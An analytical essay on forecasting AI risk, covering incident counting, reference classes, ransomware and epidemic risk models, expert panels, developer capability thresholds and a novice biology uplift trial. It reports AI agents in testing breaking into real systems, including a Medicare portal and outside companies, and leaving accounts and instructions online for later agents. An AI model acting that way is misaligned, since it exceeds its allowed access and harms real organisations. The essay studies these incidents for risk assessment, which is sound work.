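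The table now lists at least four intrusions in that half-year, counting Google's three companies as one case. The rate was therefore at least 2.7 per company-year, eight times the estimate and above the upper bound. The rate is inflated because these three developers are in the sample only because they had intrusions to disclose, but adding developers with no known intrusions would lower the estimate, the upper bound and the 2.7 figure by the same proportion.

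The forecaster's mistake was to assume that every event had been detected. Borrowing a delay curve from another field would not have helped much. Under the curve for self-driving incidents, about 69% of events spread evenly over the half-year would have been public by June 30, which raises the bound from 2 to 2.9 per company-year. In fact, none of these four events was public by then. Assuming a 10% detection probability would have given a bound of 20 per company-year, which is too high to be useful but accurately reflects how little anyone outside the companies knew.

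OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare intrusion by August 12, about eight weeks after it happened, according to documents in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The company emailed the responsible agency on September 10, and the Australian prime minister made the case public on September 23, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. For other cases, most of the known delay before publication came after discovery. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists incidents that OpenAI discovered on May 25 and published in mid-September, so at the end of June, a forecaster inside OpenAI would have had a different detection probability from one outside.

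Google's case took even longer to become public. Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) dates the intrusions to May. Irregular, which runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers, says it notified the affected developers in late July. The news broke on September 18, about four months after the intrusions.

The count for early 2026 was still growing in the autumn. By mid-October OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents of unauthorised or unwanted behaviour, not all of them intrusions. Most had occurred in May or June. The latest four all dated from June, and OpenAI had learned of three of them only in August or September (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

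A forecaster who sorted the intrusions by publication date would see none until July and a burst afterwards. Sorting by event date would show them starting in January. The burst shows only that companies began searching. Entry dates in public databases can also mislead. The OECD monitor's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated September 1, but it places the intrusions between April and July.

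### Choosing the reference class

After assigning the events to the right months, the forecaster has to decide which past cases resemble the next one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn gave an early example in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Suppose that nine in ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, but the first is a reason for Smith to avoid Madeira and the second is a reason to live there, and he can't work out his own chances from either.

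Hans Reichenbach, in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For an Englishman with tuberculosis, that would be English tuberculosis patients, provided there were reliable statistics on them. The rule is hard to apply to rare events because each narrower class contains fewer cases and may contain none. Two equally narrow classes can also give different rates. Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that choosing a reference class is a problem for the main theories of probability generally, so a forecaster can't escape it by treating the probability as a degree of belief.

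A more practical reason to choose a reference class explicitly is that it can improve forecasts. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky advised forecasters to start from the distribution of outcomes in a suitable class and only then adjust for the specific case. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, calls this the outside view and describes a team that expected to finish a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months. One member then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team took eight years. A roughly suitable class gave a better forecast than a detailed view of the project, although the class was unusually easy to identify.

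A forecaster estimating the 2027 rate of AI intrusions for a developer with no known intrusions could use data from all leading developers, or only from those that Irregular tested. The choice makes a large difference because several developers' incidents share a cause. Irregular told reporters that Google's case involved the same issue that had affected other developers, and Business Standard notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents linked to Irregular. A count by company therefore counts one cause several times, and a Poisson model, which assumes independent events, would treat these incidents as stronger evidence than they are.

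Irregular says it has since fixed the problem, but leaving those cases out would probably make the 2027 forecast too low, because another testing firm could make a similar mistake. The Medicare intrusion would count either way, because that agent was researching medical spending. It seems better to estimate a separate rate for each cause, and to lower the rate for misconfigured tests rather than delete it.

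A gamma prior lets a forecaster compromise between the rates of a broad class and a narrow one. Suppose that developers as a group had six intrusions in 12 company-years, and one particular developer had none in a year of well-monitored work. A forecaster who thinks the developers are all alike sets a = 6 and b = 12 and gets 6/13, or 0.46 a year. One who thinks the others are only loosely comparable can keep the same average but give it less weight, with a = 1 and b = 2, and gets 1/3, or 0.33 a year. Readers can see from the size of b how far the forecaster trusts the broad class.

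### Rates per run, per evaluation and per company-year

The number of events also depends on the unit chosen. Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Six of these runs entered real systems, but Anthropic counted three incidents because four of the runs attacked the same company in the same test scenario. The January case, which came from sessions outside that review, brings the total to four incidents in the first seven months of 2026.

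| Unit | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Run, counting affected runs | 6 ÷ 141,006 | 4.3 per 100,000 |
| Run, counting incidents | 3 ÷ 141,006 | 2.1 per 100,000 |
| Evaluation, if there were 1,000 scenarios | 3 ÷ 1,000 | 3 per 1,000 |
| Company-year | 4 ÷ (7/12) | About 7 a year |

An evaluation here means one scenario, which the company may run many times. Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of scenarios, so the 1,000 is only an illustration. The company-year figure is also very uncertain, because four events are consistent with a rate anywhere from about 2 to 18 a year.

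These rates give different forecasts when testing expands. If Anthropic ran every scenario twice as often, the forecast number of incidents would double using the rate per run and stay the same using the rate per evaluation. The rate per run is better if each run gives the model a new chance to misbehave, while the rate per evaluation is better for faults built into a scenario. For example, four of the six affected runs came from a scenario whose fictional target had the same name as a real website, and in further runs the model would probably have attacked the same company again. A rate per company-year suits an insurer or a regulator, but it doesn't show growth in testing and goes out of date quickly.

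Dividing by a very large number of runs can make almost any incident rate look negligible. OpenAI's retrospective review spanned "billions" of evaluation and training runs, according to Information Age. Dividing the 19 published incidents by just two billion runs gives a rate of about one in 100 million. But those are only the incidents that OpenAI found and chose to publish, and many of the runs may have given the model no opportunity to reach anything outside its environment. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI cautioned that its reports of individual cases don't reflect how often such behaviour occurs.

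### The 122 runs at the UK AI Security Institute

One set of tests from the summer of 2026 does provide a measured rate. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* dates this behaviour to July 25–28. The institute's security team noticed suspicious traffic on July 28, and staff then reviewed every run using automated scans and expert reading. The results were public by August 4, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

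The rate is 10/122, or 8.2% of runs, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 14%. AISI went through the full set, so the detection probability should be close to one and both the count and the exposure are known, which is rare for figures on agent misbehaviour.

The interval is still too narrow, because it assumes the runs were independent. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions but says they came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. One agent also left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. One misbehaving run could therefore make the next more likely to misbehave, so ten affected runs provide less information than ten independent ones would.

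The average also depends on which models AISI happened to test, and how often.

| Models | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0%, with an upper bound of about 7% |

If AISI had used only Mythos 5, the rate might have been 21% instead of 8%. The rule of three gives the upper bound in the last row, 3/44, or about 7%. That is above GPT-5.6 Sol's 3%, so the zero does not show that the other five models behave better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The zero also comes from pooling those five models, so the evidence about any one of them is weaker still.

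AISI's rate is about 1,900 times the rate per run in Anthropic's review (8.2% against 0.0043%). The two rates differ in what they count and in the opportunities the agents had. Anthropic counted runs that gained access to real systems, while AISI counted unsanctioned actions even if they failed, as the most serious attempts did. AISI also gave every agent open internet access. Anthropic's tests were supposed to have none, and its denominator includes all runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access.

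For similar reasons, a forecaster can't apply the 8% to ordinary use. AISI switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and customers can't buy the models without those filters. The task was to break into a simulated network, which rewards an agent for finding unexpected ways in. In some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the intended limits, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that error. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or use the internet for anything beyond the task. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other conditions. More generally, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that laboratory results are unlikely to give certainty about how AI systems behave elsewhere.

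Most of these conditions probably raised the rate, but the size of the effect is unknown. Applying the 8.2% rate directly to the company's one million sessions would give 82,000 sessions with unsanctioned actions, compared with an old baseline of two incidents. A more careful forecaster would multiply AISI's rate by the share of ordinary sessions that resemble its test. Those sessions would add about eight incidents per million if they made up one session in 10,000, but only 0.08 if they made up one in a million. Both figures are derived baselines, and they differ a hundredfold solely because of the assumed share. A developer could reduce that uncertainty by repeating AISI's test with its own normal filters on and measuring how often customers set comparable tasks.

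## Multiplying a risk without AI by the effect of AI

Nobody can measure a rate of deliberate misuse in the way AISI measured its agents' behaviour. Forecasters instead estimate how large the risk would be without AI, estimate how AI changes each factor the risk depends on, and multiply. For one kind of attack, the calculation is

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success

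Suppose that 10 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 7.5%, the expected harm rises by a factor of 2 × 1.5 = 3, to $30 million a year. If there were really 40 groups, the factor would still be three, but AI would add $80 million a year instead of $20 million. The estimate of added harm is therefore wrong by the same factor as the estimate of the number of groups.

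### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, an organisation that researches AI risk management, sets out a detailed version of this approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each defined by an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Split each scenario into the four factors above.
3. Estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers little or no help.
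4. Choose indicators of AI ability, such as scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
5. Ask experts what value each factor would take if an AI system reached a given score.
6. Combine the estimates and their ranges by simulation into a forecast of yearly harm.

The fifth step makes it possible to forecast risk from AI systems that do not exist yet, because experts can give values for scores that no system has reached. SaferAI argues that such numbers can at least be corrected. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and recorded damage does not rise, the analyst has to revise the model. That check requires reliable damage figures from before and after, which are scarce for the same reasons that incident counts are unreliable.

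In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI and its partners applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from phishing by an amateur to espionage by a state. They divided each attack into stages, such as gaining entry and spreading through the network. An attack must pass every stage to succeed, so they estimated the probability of passing each stage given success at the previous one, then multiplied these probabilities. They also assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders do not improve their defences in response, and both assumptions raise the forecast.

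### Where a ransomware baseline came from

The team's worked example is a ransomware attack in which a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a medium-sized business, steals its data, encrypts the originals and demands payment. The baseline numbers come from cybersecurity news, government agencies, police and security companies, and one cybersecurity expert reviewed the result.

No source gives the number of such groups, so the team started with the number of affiliates and narrowed it down. Affiliates are criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by a larger operation.

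| Step | Assumption | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of eight ransomware operations | 3 with 150 each, 5 with 50 each | 700 |
| Groups of about ten people | One third, rounded down | 200 |
| Attack businesses of the chosen size | 40% | 80 |
| Both steal and encrypt data | 40% | 32 |
| Get in through a software flaw | 29% | About 10 |

This baseline is derived from other numbers, some of which are guesses. The team chose the affiliate numbers by analogy with LockBit, a large operation with about 190 affiliates, and assumed the one-third share. It counted eight operations, although the figures it cites suggest that about 80 were active. For the share of groups that both steal and encrypt data, it used a source that gave about 40%, while other sources it lists found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases. If nearly all of those cases also involved encryption, the final number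 would be about 22 groups instead of 10, which is still within the team's range of 1 to 40.

The estimate of attempts per group has similar problems. The team calculated it in three ways. Working capacity gave 150 a year, known successes per person divided by an assumed 10% success rate gave 350, and the number of attempts needed to collect one ransom a month gave 400. The team settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500, because it put more weight on working capacity. The second and third figures depend on the 10% success rate, but the team's most likely values for the technical stages multiply to only about 6.4%. At that rate, the two figures become roughly 550 and 630, both above the top of the range.

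Multiplying the most likely values gives 10 × 200 = 2,000 attacks a year, of which about 128 would succeed technically. The low ends give 75 attacks and the high ends give 20,000, although both factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

The team argues that this is a baseline without AI because most of its statistics cover years before attackers used AI widely. In May 2024, for example, the model GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that is one of the team's two benchmarks. But some of the ransomware figures date from 2025, so the baseline includes any help attackers were already getting from AI. Suppose that 100 attacks a year would succeed without AI, that AI has already raised this to 150, and that its full effect is to triple the original number. The correct forecast is 300, but multiplying the observed 150 by three gives 450. The forecaster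 first has to divide the 150 by 1.5 to remove the effect already in the data.

Older data avoid this error but may describe a market that has since changed for other reasons. The team cites average LockBit payments of about $53,000 for US attacks between 2020 and 2023, $30,000 in 2024 and $5,000 in 2025. Police disrupted LockBit in February 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about other ransomware groups, but they show that a baseline can change tenfold within a few years without AI.

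### People and language models as judges of the AI effect

SaferAI asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI, and nine agreed. They worked only on the ransomware model for medium-sized businesses. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability, and give a low value, a high value and a reason for each. The experts then discussed their answers and revised them. Some struggled to answer consistently. One gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI ability.

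For the other eight models, the team instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to answer as five different security specialists. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. In the ransomware model, which both Claude and the experts estimated, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If all three quantities in the formula were 70% lower, their product would be 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the experts' figure. This helps explain why the experts' estimates of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times Claude's, even though both started from the same baseline. SaferAI accepts that Claude's totals may all be too low.

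With the best AI available in October 2025, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine models, and it rose most for amateur phishing. It was higher still with AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. In the other two models, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the October 2025 AI appeared to reduce expected harm.

Claude's stated reason was that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. SaferAI also found a statistical cause. For quantities, the team turned a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b into a mean with the formula

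mean = (a + 4m + b)/6

If the range for the number of ransomware groups is treated as these limits, the mean is (1 + 40 + 40)/6 = 13.5. Suppose a judge thinks AI makes no difference and keeps 10 as the most likely value, but gives a narrower range of 5 to 15. The mean becomes (5 + 40 + 15)/6 = 10, which lowers the forecast by 26%. Claude often gave ranges that were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, so part of the apparent benefit came from comparing two differently shaped distributions. SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, and this result supports that advice.

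### A sevenfold effect on an uncertain baseline

In a model published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Righetti uses the same structure to estimate the risk of epidemics started by lone attackers. He estimates that the risk would rise from 0.15% a year to about 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%, if AI gave substantial technical and planning help and nobody took further precautions. AI therefore multiplies the central estimate by about seven, while the range for the baseline, 0.02% to 1.4%, spans a factor of 70. If the true baseline is at the bottom of that range, a sevenfold increase would bring the risk to 0.14%, slightly below the central estimate without AI.

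The table applies the factor of seven to the low, middle and high baselines.

| Yearly risk without AI help | Multiplied by seven | Added risk | Equivalent to one extra epidemic every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.14% | 0.12 percentage points | 830 years |
| 0.15% | 1.05% | 0.90 percentage points | 110 years |
| 1.4% | 9.8% | 8.4 percentage points | 12 years |

These differences could change a decision. Righetti puts the central increase at about 12,000 expected deaths a year and values it at about $100 billion, which he says would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Scaled in proportion to the baseline, those figures become 1,600 deaths and $13 billion for the low baseline, and 112,000 deaths and $930 billion for the high one. People who agree about the effect of AI could therefore disagree about whether the added harm reaches $100 billion.

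The risk rises sevenfold, while the number of people capable of an attack rises 11-fold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The risk rises less because most of the newly capable people belong to large groups whose members Righetti considers less likely to attempt an attack than the specialists who were already capable. Righetti assumes that about 20% of attacks would start an epidemic, with or without AI. The yearly risk of 0.15% without AI therefore implies 0.0075 attacks a year, or about 0.08 per million capable people. With AI, the rate falls to about 0.05 per million.

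Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% without AI help and 0.6% with it, a sixfold effect. Their range for the baseline, 0.01% to 1%, was even wider than Righetti's in relative terms. The similarity between their medians and his numbers is only modest support for the model, because they were judging his analysis and may have stayed close to his estimates. SaferAI raises the same concern about the expert who reviewed its finished baseline. GovAI's web summary gives 0.1% and 0.6% as Righetti's own estimates, so anyone who quotes him should check which version the numbers come from.

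### Two expert panels with the same median

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study put the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. The superforecasters' answers were similar. In another of the panel's 13 scenarios, AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, and the median was 1.25%. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to get round safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

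The institute calls the 0.3% a baseline, but it is not a no-AI baseline like Righetti's. It is an unconditional forecast for 2028, so it includes whatever AI progress the participants expected by then. For a single consistent forecaster, the numbers must satisfy

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × q

where p is the probability that AI passes the test in time and q is the risk if it does not. Since q cannot be negative, p can be at most 20%. If p is 5%, q is about 0.24%. Group medians need not obey this equation exactly, but a low p fits what the participants believed, since most of them did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030.

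o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the condition as a result achieved in the first quarter of 2026, so o3 met it about a year early. If the participants' conditional estimate was sound, p was now 1 and the forecast for 2028 should have risen to about 1.5%.

A later panel gives some indication of whether it did. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* the institute's survey of 77 people, run alongside a trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The institute first heard about the trial in August 2025, so the panel must have answered after the o3 result was public.

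| | 2025 study | Later panel |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 46 experts, 22 superforecasters | 47 experts, 30 superforecasters |
| Event | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage |
| Year of the event | 2028 | 2028 |
| Median | 0.3% (experts) | 0.3% (whole panel) |

The forecast year cannot explain why the median stayed at 0.3%, because both surveys used the same year. The change in definition should, if anything, have raised the later figure, since the newer definition also covers outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage but fewer deaths. Chance differences between the panels are a partial explanation at best. The middle half of the later panel gave answers from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, so the median could easily have been somewhat higher or lower with other participants. But three quarters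 of the panel answered 1% or less, so a slightly different sample is unlikely to have had a median of 1.5%.

The later panel may have started from a lower risk. If its members had already included a fivefold AI effect in their answers, their median of 0.3% would imply a risk of 0.06% without AI. The median respondent did predict that language models would more than double the novices' success rate. However, the published medians don't show whether the panel assumed a low baseline with a large AI effect or a higher baseline with a small one.

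The 1.5% may also have included more than the effect of the tested skill. The 2025 participants thought the result was years away. When the institute asked them to imagine it happening by early 2026, they had to imagine AI advancing much faster than they believed it was, and probably gaining other dangerous abilities by 2028. When o3 actually passed the test, people could see what else it could and could not do. They may reasonably have concluded that the score was weaker evidence about the risk than they had supposed. Some may also have expected stronger safeguards by 2028.

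Parry and colleagues show that forecasters adjusted their answers to evidence. The trial found no statistically significant benefit from language models. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing this result, 26 lowered their risk estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The institute would need answers from the same people before and after the virology result to find out whether it should have moved the forecast in the same way.

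So it would be unfair to conclude that experts ignored their own condition. But the later panel's estimate did not rise to 1.5% as predicted, so a forecaster in 2026 should not present that figure as the current expert view. Multiplying the later panel's 0.3% by five would be worse, because its members could already take the o3 result into account, so the calculation would count the same AI progress twice.

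### When a ratio can be carried to another baseline

A forecaster can reasonably assume that AI multiplies the risk by the same amount at two baselines if they differ only in factors that AI doesn't change. The same ratio then applies to both. For example, Righetti's range for the share of attacks that would start an epidemic is 10% to 40%. Going from the low end to the high end quadruples both the baseline and the risk with AI, so the risk with AI is still seven times the baseline.

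The ratio changes if the baselines differ in the factor that AI affects. Righetti's AI scenario raises the share of science graduates with the necessary skills from 1% to 11%, an 11-fold increase. He defines this effect as 10 percentage points, so if the true share without AI were 5%, it would rise to 15%, only a threefold increase. In both cases AI would give the skills to 2 million more of the 20 million graduates, so the added risk from this group would be the same. The table of three baselines above therefore gives the right spread of added risk if the uncertainty is about attackers' intentions or the chance that an attack starts an epidemic. To the extent that the uncertainty is about skills, the spread is too wide.

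Probabilities also can't exceed 100%, so a large ratio found for an attacker who usually fails can't apply when the baseline is high. In the ransomware model, the most likely value for the probability of gaining entry is 60%, so AI can multiply it by 1.67 at most. SaferAI didn't ask its experts about stages with a baseline of 85% or more, where the largest possible factor is 1.18.

AI can increase a skill by a larger factor than it increases the risk. Parry and colleagues asked their panel to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices with language models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. This fivefold gain in skill raised the median risk forecast only from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the novices with language models succeeded, a tenfold gain, the median forecast was 1.3%. Other obstacles remain after a person has learned the laboratory work. The ransomware model has a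 similar limit, since only about 30% of victims pay after a successful attack, and the simulated experts thought AI could do little to change that.

The ratio and the baseline also need to cover the same event. Righetti's ratio applies to lone attackers, but the later panel's 0.3% also covers accidental laboratory releases, which AI help for attackers would not make more likely. Suppose half of the 0.3% came from accidents and half from lone attackers. The correct result would then be 0.15% + 7 × 0.15% = 1.2%, but multiplying the whole 0.3% by seven gives 2.1%.

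Forecasters should not multiply ratios from overlapping scenarios. The 2025 panel's estimates imply a fivefold effect if AI matched the virologists and about a fourfold effect if it enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Applying both ratios to the 0.3% risk without AI gives about 6%. But an AI system that did one of these things would be more likely to do the other, and the two forms of help would partly remove the same obstacle.

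Multiplying by a ratio doesn't work if the baseline is zero. SaferAI gives the example of amateur hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If no amateurs attempt this today, multiplying their number by any AI effect still gives zero. The forecaster has to estimate directly how many people would try once AI made the attack feasible, and how often they would succeed.

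## Capability thresholds measured against a control group

Most of the AI effects in these calculations came from expert judgement. An uplift trial measures the effect directly, by comparing people who have access to AI with a control group who don't. OpenAI and Anthropic define some of their capability thresholds in similar terms, as help that people could not otherwise get. Whether a model meets such a threshold then depends partly on the control group's success rate. If 30% of people succeed with an AI model, the uplift is 25 percentage points when 5% succeed without it, but five points when 25% do.

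### What the safety frameworks compare

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set out when each company strengthens its safeguards. Each document has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons.

| Threshold | Wording | Comparison named |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 |
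| OpenAI, Critical | "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" | None |
| Anthropic, known weapons | "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | None |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Do work that "would otherwise" require a world-leading specialist | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

A model can also reach OpenAI's Critical threshold by carrying out the whole process through connected laboratory equipment without human help. This criterion needs no control group because it measures what the model can do alone.

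OpenAI's baseline is two years earlier than Anthropic's. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so OpenAI's control group would have no modern chatbot, while the control group in Anthropic's example could use the chatbots of 2023. The same model could therefore show a larger uplift under OpenAI's wording. Neither company puts a number on "meaningful" or "significantly", so a trial alone can't show whether a model has crossed the threshold.

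OpenAI's wording may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising the framework. On September 1, OpenAI still linked to the April 2025 version.

OpenAI has also applied the High threshold without first measuring an uplift. It wrote in *ChatGPT agent*, a safety report on one of its agents, that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it added the safeguards as a precaution. It gave the same reason in *GPT-5*. In *GPT-5.6*, it treated all three models of a later family as High.

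OpenAI based the High rating for GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model released on October 30, 2026, on the model's own test scores, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). The model answered 78.3% of questions correctly on a test of hazardous biological knowledge. OpenAI then counted every refusal as correct, which raised the score to 85.0%, above the company's indicative cut-off of 80%. GPT-6 Astra has the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) but refuses more questions, and it scored 63.3% without this adjustment. These scores measure what the model knows, but not how much better a novice would do with it. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not yet set a cut-off for what it called "concerning uplift" on a newer test, in which GPT-6.2 Astra ran a simulated laboratory.

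A forecaster therefore has to distinguish when a developer will treat a model as having crossed the threshold from when people with the model will do much better than people without it. The developer's decision can depend on test scores and caution, while comparing the two groups requires a trial.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a research nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete a set of laboratory tasks. It randomly assigned 76 to a control group with internet access and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and the scorers did not know who had used AI.

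The main measure was the share of participants who completed three core tasks, which together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were low-risk. The table compares the success rates the team assumed when planning the trial with those it observed. The observed rates for single tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*.

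| Task | Without AI: assumed | Without AI: observed | With AI: assumed | With AI: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The 18.8% was a derived baseline. The team had estimated each task from pilot work and expert advice, and assumed that people who succeeded at cell culture were more likely to succeed at virus production (a correlation of 0.40). With cloning treated as independent, the chance of completing all three is

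0.585 × (0.53 × 0.42 + 0.40 × √(0.53 × 0.47 × 0.42 × 0.58)) = 0.188

The estimate for cell culture was almost exactly right, but the other two were more than three times too high. The combined rate would have been even lower if the people who succeeded at virus production had not also tended to succeed at cloning. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so the 12% who produced virus had completed both of those tasks. If success at cloning had been independent of these, only about 2% of the control group (0.12 × 0.18) would have completed all three tasks, but 6.6% did. A forecaster who multiplies success rates for separate steps can therefore get a baseline several times too low.

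### How the low baseline reduced the trial's power

Five people in the control group and four in the AI group completed all three tasks. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% statistical power, meaning a 90% chance of finding a statistically significant result if AI raised the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%. This required about 75 people per group.

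After the trial, they calculated its power for different odds ratios. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and an odds ratio of 2 means that AI doubles the odds. If the success rate without AI is p, doubling the odds gives a success rate of

2p/(1 + p)

An odds ratio of 2 would raise the success rate from the assumed baseline of 18.8% to 31.6%, or about ten more successes in a group of 77. From the observed baseline of 6.6%, it would raise the rate to 12.4%, or only four or five more successes. One or two lucky participants can hide a difference that small. The team estimated that, at the observed baseline, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3.

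The low baseline reduced the study's power to detect an odds ratio of 2 from about 58%, according to a standard approximation, to 36%. The planned power of 90% was for a larger effect, an odds ratio of about 2.9, so comparing it with the 36% would overstate the loss. To restore 90% power for an odds ratio of 2, the team would have needed about 430 people per group, nearly six times as many as it had.

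A low baseline makes a fixed gain in percentage points easier to detect, because a success rate varies less by chance near zero than near 50%. If AI had added the planned 21.6 percentage points to the observed 6.6%, the trial would have had more than 95% power to detect the gain. However, it was underpowered to detect a doubling of the odds.

### What forecasters predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 77 had predicted the success rates before the results were known. Parry and colleagues report these medians:

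| Group | Without AI | With AI | Predicted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The medians for the 30 biosecurity experts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The superforecasters came much closer to both success rates. Virologists may have struggled to imagine how hard the tasks are for a beginner, but their group was small and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

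The virologists appear to have predicted the effect of AI more accurately than the superforecasters. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it would double. The observed success rate was lower with AI than without it. (The ratio of two medians need not equal the median forecaster's ratio.) A forecaster can estimate the baseline well without estimating the uplift well, so one who needs both should check both against past results.

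After seeing the results, the panel predicted how a repeat with newer models would turn out. The median forecast for the AI group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If the control rate stayed at 6.6%, even the 2030 difference would be hard to confirm, because a trial would need about 500 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

### What the null result rules out

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with AI cutting success by three quarters or more than doubling it. To narrow the range, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in the trial (the three core tasks and two others) in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. A forecaster interested in the whole core sequence should instead use the model's estimate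 for that sequence, which was 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35, though the 1.4 figure is better known.

The trial therefore makes it unlikely that AI models from mid-2025 tripled novices' success under these conditions, but it doesn't rule out a doubling or show that the models were useless. The team estimated a 78% probability that the models helped at least somewhat with the core sequence, and 86% for a typical task. The team chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason for caution, although other versions of the statistical model gave broadly similar answers.

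The result is more informative in percentage points. The observed difference was −1.4 points, with a standard 95% interval of about −10 to +7. This interval excludes both the planned gain of 21.6 points and a gain of ten points. For these tasks, the trial can therefore rule out an effect large enough to meet a ten-point threshold, but not one large enough to meet a twofold threshold.

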